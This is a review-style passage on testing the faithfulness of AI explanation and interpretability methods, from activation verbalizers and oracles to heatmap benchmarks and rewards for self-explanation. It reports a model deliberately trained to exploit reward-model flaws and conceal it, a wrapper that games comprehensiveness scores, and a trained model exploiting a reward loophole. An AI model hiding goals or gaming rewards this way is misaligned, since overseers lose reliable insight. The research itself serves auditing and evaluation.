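A verbalizer is itself a language model with extensive knowledge, so it can produce a correct description without getting it from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a language model without any fine-tuning, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had tested both on questions such as which currency a country uses, with the country's name included in the target model's input. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a baseline model that had the target's input text but none of its activations. With Llama 3.1, the baseline answered 64 per cent correctly, the same as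 LIT and well above the 38 per cent of Patchscopes. With another model, Ministral, it beat both. Good results on these questions therefore can't show that a method reveals more than a model could infer from the input text.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people, which gave six attributes such as favourite food and sport. When asked about these people, both verbalizers scored zero on every attribute. The team then taught the verbalizer, instead of the target, a set of biographies, and LIT answered between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. A faithful reading of the target's activations should have scored about zero, because the target had never seen those biographies. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers may have been lucky guesses, but even a guess from the right list uses the verbalizer's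 knowledge and not the target's.

The zero scores are weaker evidence because the answers may not have been easy to find in the activations. In a version with more people and fewer possible values, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations got only 18 to 38 per cent right.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) designed their tests so that correct answers had to come from the target. They trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary model, then applied it to a copy of that model that had since learned something new and had not been used in the oracle's training. On their own version of the invented biographies, accuracy on three open models rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35 per cent.

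Karvonen and colleagues also used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the next best method that examines internal states. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained the secret, so these answers must have come from the activations. But the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five, and they warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

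Most tests don't separate the sources this cleanly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies text inversion as a continuing obstacle. An oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text alone. NLAs also partly invert text, since their descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. They can't reproduce everything the target model read, because their training activations came from texts longer than the descriptions.

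The question of whose knowledge appears in the text also applies to the NLA's most impressive result. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model learned about the flaws from documents describing a made-up Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of its odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, while a more established tool, the sparse autoencoder, didn't reliably help. The researchers could check the answer because they had planted the cause.

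However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so its own weights held traces of the invented documents. Some mentions of reward models could have come from those weights instead of the activation. The activation does seem to have mattered, because NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned specific flaws. Mentions that came from the verbalizer's weights are still useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, because those weights were copied from the model. But they don't show that the model was using that knowledge when it added the chocolate. Starting the verbalizer from a version of Haiku that had never seen the documents, as in the oracle experiments, would help to show which mentions came from the activation.

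### Use in monitoring

Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs to check new models before release, including Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written output is a poorer guide to problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

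Compute limits how much an NLA can monitor. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They also rule out describing every token during a large model's training, whereas sparse autoencoders or simple classifiers that read the activations might need little enough compute for monitoring at that scale.

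## When the test is also the training objective

Anthropic's team trains natural language autoencoders to maximise the fraction of variance explained, which is also the score the team reports. Many heatmap methods similarly use insertion, deletion, comprehensiveness or sufficiency in both the loss and the reported results. The risk, known as Goodhart's law, is that once people optimise a measure, it stops being a good measure of what they cared about.

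### A classifier that recognises the test

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, which also gives two methods for passing EVAL-X, shows how much comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise when the explanations don't improve. The researchers put a wrapper around a text classifier without changing the classifier or its explanation method.

The wrapper contains a second network, the case detector. With two classes, it sorts each input into one of five cases: a complete text, the highlighted words of a positive text, the highlighted words of a negative text, a positive text without its highlighted words, or a negative text without its highlighted words. Complete texts go to the original classifier, which answers as before. The wrapper gives "positive" a probability of 1 if the detector detects the highlighted words of a positive text, and 0 if it detects a positive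 text without them.

Suppose the classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Removing the highlighted words, "like" and "acting is great", leaves "I this movie. The" and lowers the probability to 0.4. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this text. Fragments like this are easy to detect because people don't write this way. On movie reviews, the detector was right 85 to 94 per cent of the time.

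The table gives results for movie reviews, with the top 10 per cent of words highlighted. A negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole review.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
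| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 with and without the wrapper, and the highlights on complete reviews were the same. But random words with the wrapper scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than any real method without it. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the average gains were 0.63 and 0.20, respectively. On two of the three remaining datasets, the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points, probably because the detector misclassified some complete texts as fragments.

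The wrapper works because accuracy depends only on complete texts, while both scores compare a complete text with a masked one. Ordinary training doesn't determine how a classifier responds to masked text. If the classifier gives its predicted class probability c on the full text, comprehensiveness can be as high as c and sufficiency as low as c − 1.

The two-input classifier allows the same freedom. If every ordinary scan shows both the lesion and the tag or neither, then sigmoid(12·x1 − 8·x2 − 2) agrees with f0 on all of them. But it gives a lesion alone a probability of almost 1 and a tag alone almost 0. On a scan with both, a heatmap that ranks the lesion first gets a comprehensiveness of 0.88 and a sufficiency of −0.12, the best possible values. On f0, the same heatmap gets 0.15 and 0.61. If we swap the weights 12 and −8, the heatmap that ranks the tag first gets the best possible values.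 These classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary scans, so whoever trains the classifier can choose which heatmap scores best.

Methods that tune the classifier on such scores, like ID-ExpO and UNIREX, can produce this effect through gradient descent, without anyone building a detector. Freezing the classifier prevents it.

### Retraining the classifier before the test

Another response is to make masked inputs familiar to the classifier. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, researchers remove the parts of every training and test image that its heatmaps rank highest, retrain the classifier on the altered images and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall means the heatmaps marked information the task needs. The wrapper's trick does not work on this test, because the retrained classifier learns its own answers for images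 with parts missing.

However, the score no longer describes f0. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* objects that the retrained model is not the one researchers set out to explain, and that nobody has given a positive argument for the repaired score. If lesion and tag always appear together, removing either one from every scan leaves accuracy unchanged, because the new classifier can read the other. ROAR then gives both heatmaps the same score, although f0 gives the tag three times the weight of the lesion. ROAR also requires a new round of training for every explanation method, and the retrained classifier may learn the label from the pattern of missing parts, as Jethani and colleagues pointed out.

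F-Fidelity, a newer test, only lightly tunes the classifier. During tuning, it hides random parts of each input, up to a fixed share, so the masks carry no information about the label. It then tests a heatmap by removing only a random portion of the highlighted parts, which keeps the amount removed within the range used in tuning. One tuned classifier can serve for every heatmap, so F-Fidelity takes less compute than ROAR.

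This approach still tests a tuned classifier, f1, instead of the original, f0. With enough tuning on random masks, f1 would behave like the fine-tuned copy in FastSHAP, which gave the lesion and the tag equal credit. It would stay close to f0 if tuned very little, but would then keep f0's erratic outputs on masked inputs. Researchers therefore have to trade off similarity to f0 against more stable outputs on masked inputs. If they then train an explainer to score well on f1, that score also becomes a training target.

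### Ten measures in one loss

Faithfulness measures often disagree about which heatmap is best. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to satisfy ten of them at once. Four hide sets of parts of the input and check whether the sum of their heatmap values correlates with the change in the classifier's output. The other six, which include insertion and deletion, hide or reveal parts in order of importance.

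The team's main theorem concerns a heatmap whose sums follow the output changes as closely as possible for every choice of hidden sets. By definition, it is optimal on the first four measures, and the team proves that its ranking is also optimal on the other six. The loss is

L = α · (1 − similarity to good existing heatmaps) − (1 − α) · (correlation between summed heatmap values and output changes)

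α starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the explainer first imitates existing heatmaps and then improves the correlation. For images, the existing heatmaps come from 14 standard methods. The team removes near-duplicates, scores the rest on all ten measures and discards any heatmap that falls in roughly the bottom 13 to 22 per cent on any of them. The classifier stays frozen and, as in FastSHAP, only supplies target numbers.

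The theorem assumes that the ideal heatmap exists. It does for f0 and a scan with both features, because hiding the lesion lowers the probability by 0.15, hiding the tag lowers it by 0.61, and hiding both lowers it by 0.76, which is the sum. It does not exist for a classifier that needs only one of two regions, A or B, to give its answer. Hiding either region alone changes nothing, but hiding both removes the answer. To match the effects of hiding A and then both, a heatmap has to give A zero and B a positive value. To match the effects of hiding B and then both, it has to give B zero and A a positive value. No heatmap can do both, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this classifier.

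DeepFaith had the best average rank over the ten measures on all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, though it tied with other methods on two. An average rank can hide many individual losses. For one classifier of retinal scans, DeepFaith came first only on insertion, and KernelSHAP had a better deletion score (0.314 against 0.356, where lower is better). *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, the version presented at ICLR in 2026, claims in its abstract that DeepFaith beats all earlier methods on all the measures. The 2025 scores don't support that. They also include identical numbers for two different tasks, one with retinal scans and one with ImageNet photographs, so at least one set must be wrong.

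The comparison also favours DeepFaith because it uses only 10 samples per input for LIME and KernelSHAP, which is far too few for KernelSHAP's estimates to stabilise on images.

All the reported gains are on measures that were also involved in training. All ten measures were used to filter the heatmaps that the explainer imitated, and the theorem links them all to the loss. The test inputs were new, so the results show that the explainer works beyond its training examples. Imitation also contributed a lot. For the same retinal classifier, adding imitation to correlation training improved the deletion score from 0.83 to 0.36, while imitation alone gave 0.46.

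Because its classifier was frozen, DeepFaith could not have raised its scores by changing the classifier, as the wrapper did. But a gain on one measure may not carry over even to a closely related one. For example, LAX, which trains for sufficient regions, led on insertion for CIFAR-10 but clearly lost on deletion.

### Rewarding language models for faithful explanations

When a language model explains its own answer, the explainer and the model being explained share the same weights, so training one also changes the other. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a faithfulness measure as a reward for reinforcement learning with two open 8-billion-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

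The method inserts text into a question and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the word influenced the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The reward is 1 when the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention across a dataset. The team balanced the datasets so that a model that always or never mentions the insertion gets a correlation of zero.

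Some insertions were random words and others were opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The scores on held-out questions from the training datasets were:

| Model | Training | Phi-CCT, random words | Phi-CCT, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| | Random words | 0.536 | 0.057 |
| | Opinions | 0.178 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 | None | 0.210 | 0.058 |
| | Random words | 0.404 | 0.069 |
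| | Opinions | 0.208 | 0.607 |

The models learned what the training rewarded, but a visible gain carried over to the other kind of insertion in only one of four cases. Cheah and colleagues describe that gain, 0.178 for Llama, as a transfer from random words to opinions, and take it as a hint that the model learned a general rule about disclosing influences. Their detailed results instead show a transfer from opinions to random words.

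Results were also uneven on questions from two datasets not used in training. The models trained on opinions reached 0.691 (Qwen3) and 0.246 (Llama), but those trained on random words stayed below 0.1. The team tested no other established measure of faithfulness, so these experiments don't show whether the gains carry over to measures that weren't rewarded in training.

The reward also has a loophole, because software counts a mention whenever the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question asks what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into one option made the model switch to another. The trained model then explained that Remy would give directions without worrying whether they were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, although the explanation never said that the word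 had changed the answer. The team checked for two other loopholes and found that the trained models didn't copy more of the prompt but did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence.

Training also changes the decisions being explained. Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the original model, and did not measure how much the trained model's decisions had changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain could come from decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

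A reward can also fail to improve its own target. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for answers that depended on its written reasoning, but neither the rewarded quantity nor any of the held-out checks improved measurably. The researchers suggest that the model's answers depended mostly on whether reasoning was present, not on what it contained, so the model could earn reward without using the reasoning more. Results also varied more between three training runs with the same reward than between different rewards. A small gain such as Llama's 0.178 could therefore be chance, because Cheah and colleagues' margins of error cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs.

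Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training on one faithfulness measure carries over to others. Using three open models and two sets of questions, they sampled several written chains of reasoning for each question, scored them on one measure and trained the model to prefer the best. They then scored the model on the other measures. This is preference training rather than reinforcement learning, but it optimises the same kind of target.

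Four of the measures alter the model's written reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or rewording it, and record how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Training on one of these measures improved another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Training on the inserted-mistakes measure made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. With Llama 3.1 on one set of questions, it raised the inserted-mistakes score from 0.097 to 0.191, while the score for cutting the reasoning short fell from 0.121 to 0.119. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rewording measure rewards a model for keeping its answer, whereas the other three reward it for changing its answer, so training on one kind can hurt the other.

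A fifth measure is whether the model's answer changes when the knowledge behind a reasoning step is erased from its weights. Training on this measure improved scores on the other measures in 47 of 55 cases, though the gains were mostly small. The gains may carry over better because this measure tests the model's stored knowledge as well as its response to altered text.

### When optimising the measure is harmless

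Developers can reply that optimising a good measure is how any method improves. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* accepts this, arguing that benchmarks exist to inspire efforts like the real advances in computer vision that lowered the error rate on ImageNet. In *FaithLM* (2026), researchers repeatedly revise a language model's explanations to raise a faithfulness score, and defend this with a theoretical analysis that finds the score sound. If unfaithful explanations could not get a high score, training on it would be harmless and even desirable.

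That condition is hard to meet because, even when faithful explanations score well, an optimiser also finds unfaithful ones that do. EVAL-X gives high scores to good selections, but also to words chosen only because they are typical of the predicted label. If training can also change the classifier, the condition must hold for every classifier that training could produce. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't meet it, since the wrapper gets near-perfect scores for random words. The score must also be calculated accurately, or the explainer can learn to exploit the errors, as REAL-X's selector probably did.

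FastSHAP comes closer than most methods, because only the exact Shapley values of the fine-tuned copy minimise its loss. A lower loss therefore helps a reader who wants those values, but it does little for a doctor who wants to know how the original model, f0, weighs the lesion and the tag.

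## Tests the explainer was not trained on

A doctor who wants to know how f0 weighs the lesion and the tag needs a test that was not used to train the explainer and that a wrong explanation could fail. Researchers have devised several such tests, mostly for heatmaps that a fixed formula computes from the classifier, so testing a trained explainer sometimes requires a different procedure.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

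In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers and recomputed its heatmaps. A heatmap that hardly changes doesn't depend on what the classifier learned, so it can't explain the classifier's decisions. They randomised the layers progressively from the output towards the input and, in a separate experiment, one at a time. They measured the change with rank correlation, which compares how two heatmaps order the pixels, and structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images.

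The gradient map of f0 would pass because its entries are the classifier's weights, (1, 3). Replacing the weights with random numbers such as −2 and 0.5 changes the map to (−2, 0.5). Gradient maps and Grad-CAM also passed on real networks. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

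Heatmaps need to be compared numerically as well as by eye. In one test, integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, because both methods multiply the gradient by the image. By then, the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomised networks had already fallen to about zero.

The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

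Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. A heatmap of pure noise, different on every run, gets almost the best possible score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which raises their score. The researchers also replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred ones and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this second test.

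Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the classifier unchanged. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little. Strongly active features in the untouched lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of features, and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other. By the team's theorem, random weights have at most about a 3 per cent chance of giving the weaker group the larger total contribution. They conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a heatmap at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

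The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. When an image contains a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both outline it.

The methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2018 do not use a trained explainer. For methods that do, researchers can randomise the classifier and then either keep the explainer fixed or train a new one.

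Randomising the classifier's weights while keeping the trained explainer fixed reveals little about whether the explainer describes the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer receives only the image and the category, so once trained it outputs the same heatmap whatever happens to the classifier, and it would fail this test even if it had learned perfectly what the classifier relies on. LAX's adapter reads the classifier's feature maps. Randomising the layers that produce them would almost certainly change its output, because it was not trained on such features, so it would pass even if the training loss had determined the whole heatmap.

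A more informative test is to randomise every layer of the classifier, train a new explainer on it with the same images, loss and settings, and compare the results. The randomised classifier has learned nothing about the objects, so if the new explainer still produces neat heatmaps centred on them, those heatmaps come from the training images, the explainer's starting weights or the loss. For LAX, randomising only the last layer would not be enough, because the adapter's input feature maps would stay the same. A classifier trained on shuffled labels is a useful extra control, since it makes confident predictions on its training images but has learned no general rule.

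This test can miss an explainer whose output doesn't depend on the classifier. The explainer that could output only a sentence about the lesion or one about the tag, with a penalty α for the tag, is an example when α is above 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so it outputs the lesion sentence for every possible classifier. Retraining it on a randomised classifier reveals the problem, because the sentence stays the same.

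If α is 0.6, the explainer still wrongly names the lesion for f0. Suppose the random weights are 0 for the lesion and 6 for the tag, with the constant still at −2. Naming the lesion then leaves a gap of 0.86 from the original probability, while naming the tag incurs only the penalty of 0.6, so the new explainer names the tag. The explainer passes because its explanation changed with the classifier, even though its sentence about f0 is false.

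### Classifiers with a planted reason

A stricter test uses a classifier whose reason the researchers know because they planted it. The explanation fails if it doesn't show that reason.

If the lesion and the planted tag always appear together, a classifier can reach full accuracy with either, so nobody knows which one its heatmap should mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, which trained networks to tell dogs from birds on backgrounds that matched the label. They could train networks that were accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both.

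To fix this, they reassign the labels at random and then add an artefact that matches the new label. Suppose a hospital replaced every diagnosis with a coin flip and printed the tag on each scan labelled "disease". Lesions would no longer predict the label, so any classifier that was right much more than half the time would have to be using the tag.

Zhou and colleagues tested explanation methods on photographs of similar bird species, using five kinds of artefact, including a watermark, blurring and a shift in colour. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were right on more than 95 per cent of test images. Networks this accurate had to rely on the artefacts, so almost all of the heatmap should fall within the altered region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, did best, with an average of 69 per cent of the heatmap inside regions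 that covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when its presence was the reason for the answer than when its absence was. For most methods and artefacts, the share of the heatmap inside the region did not clearly rise as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying on the artefact more.

They also tested selectors and predictors for text. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The selectors found these words almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, and the rest were random. The selectors then often picked the random articles too, and missed some of the useful ones.

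*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compared heatmaps between pairs of classifiers trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to the other. Some methods tended to give features too much importance. Zhou and colleagues object that a classifier in that benchmark could ignore the feature that was supposed to matter.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) first check that the classifier relies on the planted artefact. They add the artefact to inputs that lack it and that the classifier doesn't assign to the class linked to the artefact, then measure the share that switch to that class. They treat a classifier as relying on the artefact if this share is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1. Adding the tag makes f0 switch from "healthy"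 to "disease" whether or not there is a lesion, so its share is 1. The tuned classifier f1 still answers "healthy" when a tag appears on an otherwise clear scan, so its share is 0. The check doesn't require an explanation method, but only someone who already suspects the tag can run it.

The team planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the artefact. The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) for the tag. An ideal method would score high in the first and third columns and low in the others:

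| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier relies on tag | Hand X-rays, classifier ignores tag | Dogs, classifier relies on tag | Dogs, classifier ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps resembled the ideal heatmap slightly more when the classifier ignored the tag. A heatmap that marks the tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it, unless the same method leaves the tag unmarked for a normal classifier. All the methods did poorly even at showing that the classifier relied on the blurred background.

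The team also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on an artefact and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. A warning lowered the median to 2 only for TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on concepts a person names in advance. The median stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image.

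Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain evidence of a planted reason even when people don't notice it. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a detector network to tell from explanations alone which group a network belonged to, and tested it on explanations from networks it had not seen in training. With heatmaps of simple drawn shapes, the detector was right in 80 per cent of cases when the artefact was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for added noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

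This result is less encouraging for finding an unknown artefact, because each detector had trained on dozens of networks with the artefact it was looking for. A doctor with a single classifier has no such collection. The experiment does show that people may fail in a user study partly because they don't read the heatmap correctly.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train models that must use certain known features and check that their planned explanation method highlights those features. For a trained explainer, the dry run should repeat the whole training procedure with the same loss, because the loss is also being tested. However, the dry run uses a different classifier from f0, and an explainer that finds a bright watermark may still miss a faint one. The test also stops being independent if developers adjust the loss until the explainer passes. It does avoid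 one weakness of retraining-based metrics such as ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that these metrics can underrate good heatmaps when features with negative scores stay in the image.

### Editing a language model to test the measures

Researchers can also give a language model a known reason for an answer by changing one of the facts it uses. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses such edits to test the measures of faithfulness themselves.

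Causal diagnosticity tests a measure of faithfulness using two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version receives the false fact that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The measure earns 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its causal diagnosticity is the average of these points, and random scoring would get 0.5.

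The pair f0 and f1 works in the same way on a scan with a lesion and a tag. Comprehensiveness passes when computed on f0, because it ranks the tag heatmap first. When computed on f1, the fine-tuned copy, it gives both heatmaps 0, because f1 still outputs 0.88 when either feature is missing. This tie scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Zaman and Srivastava tested language models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several reasoning steps. The table shows each measure's results across the eight combinations of model family and task. The first four measures alter the model's written reasoning in the same ways as Sun and colleagues' measures. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. For simulatability, a smaller model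 tries to predict the answer with and without the explanation.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.561 | 0.893 | 0 of 8 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.435 | 0.859 | 2 of 8 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.402 | 0.639 | 2 of 8 |
| Reword the reasoning | 0.385 | 0.556 | 4 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 | 3 of 8 |
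| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 | 3 of 8 |
| Simulatability | 0.499 | 0.512 | 1 of 8 |

The measure that replaces the reasoning with dots was the only one that did significantly better than chance for both models on every task. In half of the cases, the rewording measure ranked the unfaithful explanation higher more often than not, so a developer who trained a model on it could reward the wrong explanations.

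Some of these failures come from reducing a measure to a yes-or-no result. The measure that uses dots scored 0.828 on fact checking with Qwen when it recorded how far the confidence fell, but 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Simulatability also gives a yes-or-no result. In addition, both explanations in a pair support the same answer to the same question, so they help the smaller model equally.

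The test is reliable only if the edits work. Zaman and Srivastava made most of them by adding the new fact to the prompt, and checked whether the models assigned the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. They nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because they had already learned the real capital cities. CC-SHAP's best result, 0.939, comes from the analogies, so it may mean little. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves. The explanations Qwen generated often failed to reflect the edits on two of the tasks.

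### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability can be a better test if the observer has to predict answers to new questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. If a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, for example, the observer can expect a different answer for a younger patient.

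Their observer is another language model. It sees a question, the tested model's answer and a similar question, and predicts the tested model's answer to the similar one, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove a third of the errors, and NSG is 0.33. A negative value means the explanations misled the observer.

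The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair consisted of real records that differed in at most two features, which avoided unnatural, invented changes. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent. NSG was highest on a diabetes dataset (43 per cent) and lowest on the moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

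An explanation fails most clearly when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened for about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved.

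To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were still better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other families. Across the five families, the borrowed explanations gave about nine tenths of the gain. Models from different companies may share many reasons, so the borrowed explanations could often be true of the model being explained. But a high NSG alone is weak evidence that an explanation came from the model's own reasoning.

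Mayne and colleagues suggest that the small advantage may come from models observing their own reasoning, or from what they learned during training about their usual behaviour. In the second case, a model could predict its own behaviour well without access to how it reached a particular answer.

A useful explanation can also describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose every scan at a hospital shows either both the lesion and the tag or neither. An observer who reads that f0 relies on lesions will predict every answer there correctly, so NSG would be 1, although the explanation is false. A scan with a lesion and no tag would refute it, because the observer expects "disease" and f0 gives only 0.27. Taking questions from real data keeps the inputs natural, but makes the test less likely to separate features that usually occur together.

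Mayne and colleagues would like developers to use simulatability as a training objective. This might produce better explanations, but NSG would no longer be an independent test for models trained this way.

### Inputs on which f0 and f1 disagree

For a tuned classifier, the scans that separate the lesion from the tag are also those on which it disagrees with the original. The score of f0 minus the score of f1 is

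(x1 + 3·x2 − 2) − (3·x1 + x2 − 2) = 2·(x2 − x1)

The classifiers f0 and f1 agree on every scan where x1 = x2, and they differ more as the gap between the lesion and tag values grows. A test of whether f1's explanation also holds for f0 has to use scans where x1 and x2 differ.

The test treats the explanation as a prediction. The heatmap of f1 ranks the lesion first, which implies that removing the lesion from a scan with both features will lower the probability more than removing the tag. Running both classifiers gives:

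| Change to a scan with lesion and tag | f0 | f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lesion | 0.88 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.27 |
| Remove the tag | 0.88 → 0.27 | 0.88 → 0.73 |
| Remove both | 0.88 → 0.12 | 0.88 → 0.12 |

The explanation is right about f1 and wrong about f0. Removing both features would not have revealed this, because the classifiers agree on the ordinary scan that results. The same test can also confirm an explanation. If f1's heatmap had ranked the tag first, the first two rows would have supported it as an explanation of f0 and refuted it as an explanation of f1.

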